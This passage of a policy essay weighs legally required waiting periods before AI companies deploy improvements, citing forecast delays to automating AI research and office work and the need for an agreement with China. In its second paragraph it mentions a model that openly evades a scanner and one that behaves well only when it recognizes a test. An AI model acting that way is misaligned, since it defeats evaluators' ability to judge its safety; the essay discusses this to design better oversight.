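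The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time the proposals would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. They are very uncertain and assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue during it.

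How long a wait should be depends on how quickly faults appear. A one-day wait would have spared five of the six men in London, because the first man fell ill within hours. Sixty days might well be enough to catch a model that openly evades a scanner. Nobody knows how many days it would take to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, so a fixed period also needs a rule that extends the wait until evaluators have specific evidence of safety. The agency's power to extend the wait could serve this purpose if the law specified what evidence to ask for.

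A wait required by law would partly solve the problem of rivals, because it would bind every company under American law, not just the one willing to stop, but it wouldn't bind companies in China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.
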